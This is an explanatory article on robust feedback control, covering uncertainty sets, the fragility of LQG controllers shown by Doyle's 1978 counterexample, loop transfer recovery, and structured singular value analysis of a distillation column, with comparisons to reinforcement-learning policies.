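# Robust control with uncertainty sets, and what it offers learned policies

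## Why a controller is designed for a set of systems

Robust control is the branch of control engineering for systems whose behaviour the designer knows only roughly. Engineers call the system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a chemical column or a robot arm. The controller is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into inputs to it. The plant and controller, connected so that each acts on the other, form the closed loop. Engineers ordinarily design a controller for one mathematical model of the plant, called the nominal model. In robust control, they specify a set of candidate models, called the uncertainty set, and look for one controller that works for all of them.

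A controller is designed for a set of systems because no model is exact. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, give the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments that actuators must keep aligned. Wind gusts push the segments about, which makes the inputs uncertain. The plant itself is also uncertain, because nobody can model the motion of the segments and actuators with infinite precision. A set of plants describes this second kind of uncertainty. Trusting a design on the real system always takes what Doyle and his co-authors call a "leap of faith", but designing for a set makes that leap smaller.

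### The smallest example

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, with an input u and one constant a:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t)

If the controller multiplies the current measurement by a fixed gain k, so that u(t) = k x(t) at time step t, the closed loop is x(t+1) = (a + k) x(t). After t steps the state is (a + k)^t times its starting value, so it returns to zero, and the loop is stable, exactly when |a + k| is below 1.

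Now suppose the designer knows only that a lies in [0.3, 1.8]. For a given k, a + k ranges from 0.3 + k to 1.8 + k, and this whole range must lie strictly between −1 and 1. The lower end requires k > −1.3 and the upper end requires k < −0.8, so any gain strictly between these bounds stabilises every plant in the set. The middle one, k = −1.05, keeps a + k between −0.75 and 0.75, so a disturbance shrinks by at least a quarter at each step whatever a is. Any other gain moves one end of this range further from zero.

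By the same arithmetic, the best gain for an interval of width w is minus its midpoint, which leaves a worst value of w/2. A fixed gain on the current measurement can therefore cover an interval only if its width is below 2.

Even when such a guarantee is possible, it can reduce performance on the true plant. If a is really 0.3, the plant multiplies a disturbance by 0.3 at each step without control and by −0.75 with k = −1.05, so the robust controller is worse than no controller. This loss of performance on the true plant, accepted to guard against other plants in the set, is called conservatism.

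### One controller, chosen before the plant is known

The robust problem asks whether a single controller K stabilises every plant P in the set. It is much easier to ask whether each plant P has some controller K that stabilises it, because K can then differ from plant to plant. With a anywhere in [0, 3], each plant has such a controller, since k = −a brings the state to zero in one step. No single fixed gain stabilises all of them, because an interval of width 3 is too wide. *A case of mu-synthesis as a quadratic semidefinite program* (2013) formally states the problem as a search for a single controller. The true plant corresponds to some member of a prescribed set "but is otherwise unknown", and the controller has to work for every member.

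The answer also depends on which controllers are allowed. A static controller, like the gain above, uses only the current measurement. A controller with memory uses past ones too, for example

u(t) = −1.5 x(t) − 0.6 x(t−1)

With this controller the closed loop is x(t+1) = (a − 1.5) x(t) − 0.6 x(t−1). Its decay rate is the magnitude of the roots of z² − (a − 1.5) z + 0.6. For every a in [0, 3], the roots are a complex pair of magnitude √0.6, about 0.77. Remembering one measurement lets the controller cover an interval twice as wide as [0.3, 1.8] at nearly the same worst-case rate.

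The calculation with roots assumes that a, though unknown, never changes. If a can instead jump between 0 and 3 at each step, always to the value that gives the two terms on the right the same sign, then |x(t+1)| = 1.5 |x(t)| + 0.6 |x(t−1)|, and the state eventually grows by a factor of about 1.83 per step. The static gain k = −1.05 on [0.3, 1.8] still works when a changes, because each step shrinks the state whichever value in the interval a takes. So a guarantee for a fixed unknown plant does not automatically hold for a changing one. Such a guarantee also assumes that the true plant is in the set, and it uses no probabilities over the members, so an implausible corner of the set counts as much as its centre.

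The designer separately chooses what the controller must achieve for every plant in the set. Robust stability means that one controller stabilises every plant. Robust performance means that it also meets a performance target for every plant. In the scalar example, requiring disturbances to shrink by at least 20% per step narrows the usable gains from (−1.3, −0.8) to [−1.1, −1.0]. No single gain meets a 30% target for the whole set, although each plant alone could meet it easily. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook on controllers that adjust themselves during operation, describes robust performance as the harder of the two problems and offers adaptation as a way to improve on a robust design.

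### The kinds of set

Describing some of the sets requires three terms from the frequency domain. All three can be explained with the plant dy/dt = 2y + k u, whose output is y.

- The transfer function is the ratio of output to input once the Laplace transform has turned differentiation into multiplication by a variable s. Here it is P(s) = k/(s − 2).
- The frequency response is the transfer function at s = jω, where j is the imaginary unit and ω a frequency: P(jω) = k/(jω − 2). Its magnitude is the factor by which the plant amplifies a sine wave of that frequency, and its angle is the shift in phase.
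- A pole is a value of s at which the denominator vanishes, and it is unstable if its real part is positive. Here s − 2 = 0 gives s = 2, and the plant left alone drifts away like e^(2t). (In the step-by-step plant above, the pole is a itself, and a disturbance grows when |a| exceeds 1.)

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of plants, perhaps one for each operating condition. Stabilising all of them with one controller is called simultaneous stabilisation.

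A second kind of uncertainty set lets physical parameters range over intervals. Doyle and his co-authors give two examples. The first is the plant 1/(s² + as + 1), which could be a mass on a spring with uncertain damping a. The second is k/(s − 2), with the gain k anywhere from 0.1 to 10. The controller u = −c y turns this second plant into dy/dt = (2 − kc) y, so any c above 20 stabilises the whole family, even though the gain can vary by a factor of 100.

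Neither a list nor an interval covers behaviour that the equations leave out, such as a vibration nobody modelled. For this, engineers draw a ball around the frequency response of the nominal model P. The set contains every plant P̃ that has the same unstable poles as P and satisfies, at every frequency,

|P̃(jω)/P(jω) − 1| ≤ |W(jω)|

where W is a weight that usually grows with frequency, because models are worse at describing fast motion. Doyle and colleagues think that every model used for feedback design should include some uncertainty of this sort, and they value the ball because it allows a simple, exact test for robust stability. But a ball can be far too big. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* point out that it includes models of arbitrarily large order, which greatly overstates the uncertainty if only a few parameters are in doubt.

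An example from *Feedback Control Theory* shows how a disc can include plants that the real uncertainty doesn't. The nominal plant is 1/s², the true one has an additional delay of up to 0.1 seconds, and the book covers the delay with the weight W(s) = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1). At 10 radians per second, the delay can shift the phase of the response by at most one radian and doesn't change its magnitude. But the disc's radius there is about 1.5 times the magnitude of the nominal response, so the disc also contains plants whose response is zero or has the opposite sign, and the controller must cope with those too. Using a disc doesn't always make the condition on the controller stricter. For k/(s − 2), replacing the interval of gains with a disc around a nominal gain of 5.05 leaves the condition on the simple controller unchanged at c > 20.

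The last kind of set comes from measurements. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, fit the parameters of a linear plant to experimental data and draw an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. Because the true parameters are fixed, this probability describes the experiment, which could have given misleading data.

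### The quadratic cost and the language of policies

Much of the work on learned controllers uses one standard measure of performance. Let the plant be x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), where x and u are now vectors, A and B are matrices and w is random noise. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimises the long-run average

J = lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) E[ Σ x(t)ᵀ Q x(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t) ]

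with Q and R chosen by the designer to weigh deviations of the state against control effort. When A and B are known and the state is measured, the best controller is a static one, u = K x, and a standard matrix equation (the Riccati equation) yields K. The cost is finite exactly when every eigenvalue of A + BK has size below 1, the matrix version of |a + k| < 1.

When A and B are unknown, the most direct approach is certainty equivalence, which *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) describes as fitting a model to data and then designing as if that model were true. In the scalar example, suppose the estimate is a = 1.05, the midpoint of the interval, and Q, R and the noise variance are all 1. The LQR gain for that estimate is k = −0.66, which is outside the range that stabilises every system in the set. The table compares the costs of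 this gain and the robust gain for three possible true values of a.

| True a | Lowest possible cost | Certainty equivalence, k = −0.66 | Robust gain, k = −1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 4.81 |
| 1.05 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.10 |
| 1.8 | 3.52 | infinite | 4.81 |

If the estimate is right, the robust gain has about a quarter higher cost. If a is 1.8, certainty equivalence gives a + k = 1.14 and the loop diverges. The LQR gain is small because the cost includes control effort, and it is optimal for the plant it was computed for. The robust gain, −1.05, has the lowest worst-case cost of any static gain over the interval, though at a = 0.3 its cost is nearly three times that of the LQR gain. The choice between them depends on how good the estimate is. Mania and colleagues note that guaranteeing stability with certainty equivalence requires a much smaller model error than a robust design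 does.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, has its own terms for most of these ideas. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares its terms with those of control theory.

| Control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Controller | Policy |
| Plant | Environment |
| Control input | Action |
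| Cost, to be minimised | Reward, to be maximised |
| Cost-to-go (expected future cost) | Value function (expected future reward) |

Reinforcement learning and control differ more in practice than in terminology. Reinforcement learning developed on simulators, where a policy can fail millions of times without damaging anything, and its aim is to maximise reward. Control engineers work on physical plants and, as Vernade and colleagues put it, have historically treated optimality as secondary to stability. However, a simulator is also a model, and a policy trained on a single simulator is much like a certainty-equivalent controller, which is designed as if its model were exact. Domain randomisation, common in robotics, trains one policy to perform well on average over simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Like robust control, it uses a set of plants, but it also assigns probabilities to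 them.

### How the field formed

Guarantees for a whole class of systems are older than the term "robust control". Fradkov and Polyak, in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, trace them to a 1944 paper by Lur'e and Postnikov on absolute stability, which concerns loops containing a nonlinear element whose graph is known only to lie between two straight lines. In 1948 Aizerman asked whether such a loop is always stable if it is stable with every linear element between those lines. That year Neimark published a method for drawing the boundary of the stable region in a system's parameter space, which is practical only for a few parameters. In 1978 Kharitonov proved the more surprising result that a family of polynomials whose coefficients each range over an interval is stable if four particular members are. For degree ten, this means checking four polynomials instead of all 2,048 extreme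 combinations of coefficients. Researchers hoped for similar shortcuts for matrices with interval entries and for discrete-time systems, but found none.

In the United States, interest in robustness grew out of practical failures. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace it to Michael Athans's laboratory at MIT in 1975. The favoured method was then LQG, which combines the LQR with a filter that estimates the state from noisy measurements. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine had made the vessel surface unexpectedly, and a study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft had also given disappointing results. In 1976 Safonov and Athans began to use "robustness" to mean how much the plant can change before the loop becomes unstable. Two years later John Doyle showed by counterexample that an LQG loop may tolerate almost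 no change. Speakers at the American Control Conference workshop *40 years of robust control* (2014) dated the field from that year.

In 1981 George Zames introduced H-infinity control, which limits the peak of a frequency response and so suits uncertainty in the form of a ball. In 1982 Doyle defined the structured singular value, a measure for plants with several separate uncertainties. That same year, Doyle, Wall and Stein observed that a performance target can be written as an additional, fictitious uncertainty, so that a robust performance problem becomes a robust stability problem.

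Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, highlights a change in how people read the small-gain condition, a 1960s result that a loop is stable if the gain around it stays below one. As a statement about a single plant, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. It becomes necessary too when applied to a suitably chosen set of plants, so a controller that fails the test is certain to fail on at least one plant in the set.

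## The 1978 proof that an optimal controller can have no safety margin

Engineers commonly use two numbers to measure how close a loop is to instability. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the gain around the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the phase shift the loop can tolerate. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications that required both margins for piloted aircraft, to cover modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear and maintenance mistakes. In the 1970s theorists found that an LQR automatically has generous margins.

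### What an LQR tolerates

Suppose the designer computes the LQR for dx/dt = Ax + Bu, but the true plant responds to m times u instead of u. If an actuator is 20% weaker than its data sheet says, m is 0.8. According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong proved in a 1975 master's thesis that the loop stays stable for any m above one half, with no upper limit. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the analysis to a wide class of changes in the plant, including phase errors of up to 60 degrees at each input.

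Both numbers follow from an inequality of Rudolf Kalman's. For a plant with one input, let L(jω) be the frequency response of the plant and controller in series. If the controller is an LQR, then at every frequency

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1

so the curve that L traces in the complex plane never enters the disc of radius 1 around the point −1. An input gain of m multiplies L by m, and the loop can lose stability only if mL passes through −1, which means that L passes through −1/m. For any m above one half, −1/m lies between −2 and 0, inside the disc, where L cannot go. A pure phase shift can only cause trouble where |L| = 1, and the points on that circle that lie outside the disc are at least 60 degrees away from −1. Lehtomaki and colleagues also give the rule for a curve that only keeps a smaller distance α from −1: the gain can vary from 1/(1 + α) to 1/(1 − α), and the phase by arccos(1 − α²/2).

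MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) restates the guarantee as an uncertainty set. The true frequency response may be 1 + δ times the nominal one, where δ is any complex number with real part of at least −0.5. A designer who optimised for a single model therefore also got robust stability over a large set. Engineers still rely on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based aircraft controller with a rival whose margins are just as large on the plant tested. It cites as an advantage of the LQR-based controller that its margins hold at every flight condition without further checking.

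The guarantee covers only errors that act as a multiplier at the input. With several inputs, it also depends on the form of the weight R, and Lehtomaki and colleagues announce an example of an LQR with vanishingly small gain margins. The guarantee also holds only in continuous time. The discrete-time LQR gain of −0.66, computed earlier for a = 1.05, fails once m exceeds about 3.1. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time LQR whose upper margin can be made arbitrarily small.

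### Adding the Kalman filter

An LQR needs the whole state, and most plants have sensors for only part of it. The filter that LQG control uses to fill the gap, called a Kalman filter, is a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant. The copy receives the same input u, and the filter continually corrects it towards the measurement y = Cx + v, where v is sensor noise:

dx̂/dt = A x̂ + B u + k (y − C x̂)

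The gain k minimises the mean squared error of the estimate x̂ for the noise levels the designer assumes. The controller then applies the LQR gain to x̂ as if it were the true state. When the model is exact, this combination is optimal, and the closed-loop poles are the LQR poles together with the filter poles.

But the filter contains B. If the true plant responds to mBu, the filter's copy of the plant still uses Bu, so the estimate acquires an error that depends on the controller's own actions, and the two halves of the design no longer separate. It was an open question whether any of the LQR's guaranteed margin survives this. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose whole abstract reads "There are none," showed that none of it does.

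### The counterexample

The plant has two states, one input and one measurement:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

In matrix form, with semicolons between rows, A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0]. The true plant's input matrix is mB, and the designer assumes that m = 1. The disturbance w has intensity σ and enters both states, while the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so Q = q[1 1; 1 1] and R = 1.

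The Riccati equations for this plant can be solved by hand. The optimal controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter adds d(y − x̂₁) to both of its state equations, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If both states were measured exactly, the closed loop would have the polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, which is stable whenever m is greater than 2/f. Since f is always above 4, this limit is below one half, as the guarantee requires. With q = 1, the limit is 0.472.

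With the filter in the loop there are four states, two in the plant and two in the copy. The closed-loop polynomial becomes

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df] s + [1 + (1 − m)df]

At m = 1 it factors into s² + (f − 2)s + 1 and s² + (d − 2)s + 1, both stable. The gain error appears only in the last two coefficients, each time multiplied by df. A stable polynomial of this form needs all its coefficients to be positive, so m must satisfy

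1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

For q = σ = 1, both f and d are 4.24 and the bounds are 0.875 and 1.056. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for stability. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, which also compares products of the coefficients, confirms the upper bound but raises the lower one to 0.921. The loop therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is 6% stronger than the designer thought, or 8% weaker. The nominal poles don't reveal this fragility. They are at −0.62 and −1.62, both double, so disturbances die away smoothly.

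Larger weights make it worse, because df grows with both:

| q = σ | f = d | Gains m for which the loop is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.938 to 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.9905 to 1.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002 | 0.9990 to 1.000001 |

Reducing q and σ hardly helps, because d and f always exceed 4. The upper limit therefore stays below 1 + 1/16, and the gain can never rise by more than 6.25%. The margin shrinks as q and σ grow, which was awkward for practitioners, who had treated a lower penalty on control input and a larger assumed disturbance as ways to make a design less sensitive.

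### What the example proves

However small an input-gain error is, some LQG controller cannot tolerate it. Optimality for one plant does not guarantee that a controller will work on similar plants, so a designer has to check the margins of each LQG design separately.

Margins can be small even when the plant is stable without any control. Lee and colleagues construct such a plant, which becomes arbitrarily fragile under LQG as the control penalty and the sensor noise go to zero together. A better sensor can thus make the optimal controller more fragile, because the optimal design uses the more accurate measurements to act more aggressively. Lee and colleagues call the unstable variant of their example contrived, but they report similar sensitivity in plants that respond strongly to inputs in some directions and weakly in others.

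The problem also occurs in practice. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed LQG controllers to align mirrors in the LIGO observatory. All had phase margins below 10 degrees, but engineers usually want at least 30. MacMillan and McCuller kept the noise objective and added an H-infinity limit on the peak of the closed-loop frequency response.

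Replacing the equations with trial and error does not remove the fragility either. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) took a sampled version of the counterexample with both weights at 1,000 and tuned a four-parameter policy by gradient ascent on the reward, from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy performed 8.3% worse than the optimum on the objective and was stable only for input gains between 0.963 and 1.011. That range is somewhat wider than the exact optimum's, 0.980 to 1.0007, but still far too narrow to use. The fragility comes from the objective, so any method that optimises the objective well will tend to produce a fragile controller. Adding more process noise during training reduces the margins, because noise is an external disturbance whereas a gain error changes the loop itself. Training with randomly varied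 input gains did widen the margins, but worsened performance on the objective.

LQG designs are not always fragile. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", because the policy becomes exceptionally fragile once the design accounts for noisy measurements. That is right about the counterexample but too strong as a general statement. For example, the plant and q = 1 can stay the same while the disturbance enters only through the input, in the second equation. If the disturbance is a million times as intense as the sensor noise, the ordinary LQG controller is stable for any m from 0.52 to 6.05.

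### Getting the margins back

This suggests designing the filter as if a large disturbance entered at the plant's input, even where the real disturbance is different. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned this idea into a procedure now called loop transfer recovery. As the fictitious disturbance grows, the filter relies less on its prediction of the input's effect and more on the measurement, so an error in B matters less. In the limit, the loop has the same frequency response as the LQR, and therefore the same margins.

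The table applies this to the counterexample with q = 1. Only the noise assumed in the filter design changes; the real noise w still has intensity 1 and enters both states. The last column is the average cost under the real noise when m = 1.

| Noise assumed in the filter design | Stable gains m | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The real noise (ordinary LQG) | 0.92 to 1.06 | 401 |
| At the input, intensity 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 411 |
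| At the input, intensity 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 1,019 |
| At the input, intensity 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 240,000 |
| No filter, both states measured exactly | 0.47 upwards | 21 |

At an intensity of 10¹² the gain range runs from 0.474 to more than 167, and the phase margin is 61.4 degrees against the LQR's 61.8, so recovery works. But the cost column shows that such a high intensity is impractical with this sensor, because the filter relies so heavily on its measurements that it passes their noise on to the actuator. An intensity of 100 is a more plausible compromise, with about two and a half times the optimal cost and tolerance for a gain 35% too high or 23% too low. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, describes the same trade-off between robustness and response to noise in general terms.

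A PID controller, which reacts to the error, its integral and its rate of change, can stabilise the same plant with a safety margin, using the same single measurement. With one standard tuning, the system remains stable for any input gain above 0.33 and has a phase margin of 46 degrees. However, this controller is infinitely bad by the quadratic criterion, because it passes sensor noise directly to the input and ideal white noise has infinite variance.

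Good gain and phase margins don't protect against every error. With q = 1, the LQR on this plant can tolerate a delay of 0.27 seconds. With q = 1,000,000, its phase margin rises to almost 90 degrees, but the loop is so fast that a delay of 1.6 milliseconds destabilises it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Loop Transfer Recovery* restricts recovery to plants with as many inputs as outputs and no unstable zeros. An unstable zero is a value of s with positive real part at which the transfer function vanishes, and it typically makes the output move the wrong way at first. Lee and colleagues point out that some plants with such zeros lack robustness under any controller.

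## A distillation column and the shape of the uncertainty set

Gain and phase margins describe one loop at a time. A plant with two inputs can have an error in each actuator, and a controller that works with either error alone may fail when both occur. Schuster (2023), in *Robust Stability and Performance Analysis for MIMO Systems*, gives the example of a spinning satellite. If one input has exactly the gain the designer assumed, the loop stays stable when the other's gain rises by any amount or falls by less than 100%. But if one gain is 10% higher than assumed and the other 10% lower, the loop becomes unstable.

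For such plants the designer has to describe the errors jointly. A distillation column shows how much depends on the way this is done.

### The column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, studied a column whose top product should be 99% light component and whose bottom product should be 1%. The controller adjusts two flows. The reflux L is condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup V is vapour sent up from the bottom. With time in minutes, their linear model from changes in L and V to changes in the top and bottom compositions is

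P(s) = 1/(75s + 1) · [87.8 −86.4; 108.2 −109.6]

(The 1988 paper has entries a hundred times smaller, but this is only a choice of units.)

The two flows have nearly equal and opposite effects. Raising L by one unit and lowering V by one unit eventually changes the top composition by 174.2, whereas raising both by one unit changes it by only 1.4. The first move changes how much product leaves at each end, while the second changes only how much material circulates inside the column. The plant's gain is 142 times larger in its strongest direction than in its weakest, so engineers call it ill-conditioned. The controller can't ignore the weak direction, because making both products purer at once requires a large move in that direction.

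Neither flow changes exactly as commanded. Skogestad and colleagues assume each change may be up to 20% too large or too small, which they consider reasonable for process control.

### Multiplicative uncertainty and the small-gain test

To turn these errors into a set of plants, write the true plant as

P̃ = P(I + WΔ)

where Δ is any stable system of size at most 1 at every frequency and W is a weight that sets the scale. The size of a matrix here means its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. With one input, this is the ball around the nominal frequency response described earlier. Engineers call it multiplicative uncertainty. For the column, the weight is

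W(s) = (s + 0.2)/(0.5s + 1)

This gives an error of 20% for slow changes, 100% at about one radian per minute and 200% for very fast ones. According to Schuster, it roughly covers a 20% gain error together with a neglected delay of 0.9 minutes.

To test whether a controller K stabilises the whole set, separate the unknown part of the loop from the known part. Let u be the controller's command and d = WΔu the error that the actuators add to it. The controller reacts to the plant's output, so u = −KP(u + d), and solving for u gives

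u = −T d, where T = (I + KP)⁻¹KP

T is the complementary sensitivity at the plant's input. The error d produces −Td, and WΔ turns this back into d, so the loop consists of a known system WT and the unknown Δ. By the small-gain test, if K stabilises the nominal plant, it stabilises every plant in the set exactly when the peak gain of WT over all frequencies is below 1.

The proof of the "if" half replaces Δ by cΔ and raises c from 0 to 1, so that the error grows gradually. The loop is stable at c = 0. Its poles move continuously with c, so before becoming unstable it would have to sustain an oscillation at some frequency. The oscillation's amplitude would have to be unchanged after each trip around the loop. But WT shrinks it and cΔ cannot enlarge it, so no such oscillation exists.

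For the "only if" half, suppose that WT has a gain σ of at least 1 at some frequency. Then there are unit vectors v and y such that −WTv = σy. Let Δ map y to v/σ and everything perpendicular to y to zero. Its size is 1/σ, which is at most 1, so the corresponding plant is in the set. With this Δ, the signal v returns unchanged after one pass around the loop, so the loop oscillates forever.

This second argument works only if the set contains the Δ just constructed. That Δ is generally a full complex matrix, so the set must allow errors of any phase and errors that couple one actuator to the other. The set must also allow Δ to vary with frequency, because the chosen value has to be extended to a stable system that stays within the limit at all other frequencies. If the designer knows that the actuators are independent, or that the errors are pure gain errors, that Δ may not correspond to any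 possible plant, and the test can then reject a controller that would have worked.

NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025), a workshop lecture, considers only errors strictly smaller than 1, so a peak gain of exactly 1 is acceptable. The "if" half needs none of these assumptions about the set. With a different proof, it also holds for errors that are nonlinear or change with time, and later methods based on integral quadratic constraints start from this result.

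### A stable loop that responds badly

An obvious controller for the column inverts the model:

K(s) = (0.7/s) P(s)⁻¹

On the nominal plant, the closed loop responds identically in the strong and weak directions. Each composition moves to its new target with a time constant of 1.43 minutes, without disturbing the other. T is 0.7/(s + 0.7) times the identity matrix, and the peak gain of WT is 0.53. The controller therefore stabilises every plant in the set, and would still do so if the errors were nearly twice as large.

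Now let L change by a fraction e₁ more than commanded and V by e₂ more. The plant and controller in series are then (0.7/s)(I + PEP⁻¹), where E is the diagonal matrix of the two errors and

PEP⁻¹ = [35.1e₁ − 34.1e₂, −27.7e₁ + 27.7e₂; 43.2e₁ − 43.2e₂, −34.1e₁ + 35.1e₂]

If both errors are +20%, almost everything cancels and the loop just becomes 20% faster. If they are +20% and −20%, the matrix is [13.8 −11.1; 17.3 −13.8], far larger than the identity matrix it is added to. The factors 35.1 and 34.1 are, up to sign, the plant's relative gains, a standard measure of how strongly its inputs interact.

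The loop nevertheless remains stable, because I + PEP⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as I + E, namely 1.2 and 0.8. The closed-loop poles only move from −0.7 to −0.84 and −0.56. But if the operator asks for a change of 1 in the top composition and none at the bottom, the response is

top = 1 − 35.1 e^(−0.84t) + 34.1 e^(−0.56t)

bottom = 43.2 (e^(−0.56t) − e^(−0.84t))

The large terms cancel at the start but die away at slightly different rates, so after about a minute and a half the top composition has changed by 5.8 instead of 1 and the bottom composition by 6.4 instead of 0. Skogestad and colleagues saw the same in simulation, with both compositions reaching about 6. As in the LQG counterexample, checking the poles does not reveal the problem.

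To change only the top composition, the controller has to raise L by 0.399 and V by 0.394. The compositions are very sensitive to the difference between these two changes, which should be 0.005. With the errors, the actual changes are 0.479 and 0.315, so the difference is 0.164, or 32 times what the controller intended. No feedback gain removes this sensitivity as long as the controller relies on inverting the model. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) repeated the study with a more realistic column model and also found that input errors make this type of controller unacceptable.

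### The structured singular value

The small-gain test misses the bad response because it only concerns stability. To include performance, let the sensitivity S̃ be the transfer function from a change in the targets to the remaining error, and require the peak gain of W_P S̃ to be below 1 for every plant in the set. For the column, Skogestad and colleagues use

W_P(s) = (0.5s + 0.05)/s

This requires errors to vanish in the long run and sets a modest minimum speed. It also limits the loop to amplifying errors by at most a factor of two at any frequency. The inverting controller easily meets the requirement on the nominal plant, where the peak gain is 0.50.

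A performance target can be treated as a fictitious uncertainty. By the small-gain test, the gain from targets to weighted errors is below 1 exactly when the loop would stay stable with every system Δ_P of size at most 1 feeding the errors back into the targets. Robust performance is therefore the same as robust stability against a larger, block-diagonal uncertainty, with the two actuator errors δ₁ and δ₂ and the matrix Δ_P on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

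Because of those zeros, the ordinary small-gain test is too strict. It would also guard against meaningless errors, such as one that feeds reflux into the targets. The structured singular value μ takes the zeros into account. For a matrix M, find the smallest Δ with the required pattern for which I − MΔ is singular, so that the loop can sustain an oscillation. Then

μ(M) = 1/(size of that Δ)

and μ is 0 if there is no such Δ. A large μ is bad, because it means that a small error is enough. If M describes the known part of the loop, the loop is robustly stable exactly when μ(M) is below 1 at every frequency.

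How much the pattern matters depends on M. For M = [2 2; −1 −1], Schuster finds that the smallest Δ that makes I − MΔ singular has size 0.316 if Δ can be full and 0.333 if it must be diagonal, so μ is 3.16 for full matrices and 3 for diagonal ones. For M = [0 100; 0.01 0], a full matrix of size 0.01 is enough. With a diagonal Δ, the determinant of I − MΔ is 1 − δ₁δ₂, so at least one of the two errors has to reach size 1. Therefore μ is 100 for full matrices and 1 for diagonal ones.

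The table gives the peak values that Skogestad and colleagues computed for the column. A value below 1 means the controller meets the requirement.

| Controller | Performance on the nominal plant | Robust stability | Robust performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting, gain 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Inverting, best gain (0.14) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.29 |
| Two separate PI loops | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
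| μ-optimal | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |

The inverting controller passes the first two tests with a factor of almost two to spare but fails the third badly. With a peak of 5.78, the designer can get a guarantee only by shrinking both the errors and the performance demand by that factor, which would reduce the allowed input error at low frequencies from 20% to about 3.5%. Schuster computes a worst-case weighted error of 45 for the full set, where the requirement is 1.

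This can't happen with one input and one output, because μ is then the sum of the two separate gains, |W_P S| + |WT|. Peaks of 0.50 and 0.53 can give at most 1.03. Skogestad and colleagues think this partly explains why classical control theory, which mostly dealt with single loops, paid little attention to robust performance.

The two PI loops each use one flow to control one composition, and they do not compensate for the plant's directions. Errors in the flows hardly affect their response, but it is poor even without them. Disturbances decay with a time constant of 0.21 minutes in the strong direction and 30 minutes in the weak one. The μ-optimal controller is a compromise that, at low frequencies, is 2.1 times stronger in one direction than in the other, compared with 142 times for the inverting controller.

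### The same 20% in different shapes

A controller's score depends on the size of the errors, where they enter the model, and which combinations of them the set allows. If the designer moves the same weighted uncertainty from the plant's inputs to its outputs, so that P̃ = (I + WΔ)P, the inverting controller's peak μ for robust performance drops from 5.78 to 0.96. The controller would then appear to pass, since its peak μ is below the limit of 1, even though the real errors are in the input flows.

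Skogestad and colleagues also considered the same column with the controller setting the distillate flow D directly instead of the reflux. The plant is still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 71. But an error in the boilup no longer disturbs the balance between the two products, and errors of +20% and −20% now give a matrix PEP⁻¹ with no entry above 0.23. If the two actuator errors are independent, an inverting controller achieves a peak μ of about 0.95, or 0.63 after retuning. If the designer instead allows a full matrix Δ, the peak before retuning rises to about 4.1, because the set then includes plants in which changing the boilup also changes the distillate flow. A designer who relied on that figure would reject a good controller. With reflux and boilup as inputs, the full and diagonal sets give the same result.

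An even worse mistake would be to let the four gains in the matrix vary independently. Errors of only 0.7% in each could then make the matrix singular, and the two compositions would be impossible to control separately. Skogestad and colleagues reject this set because the gains of a real column vary together and the physics rules out a singular matrix. They recommend modelling errors where they physically occur but combining similar sources where possible, since many independent worst cases are unlikely to occur at once.

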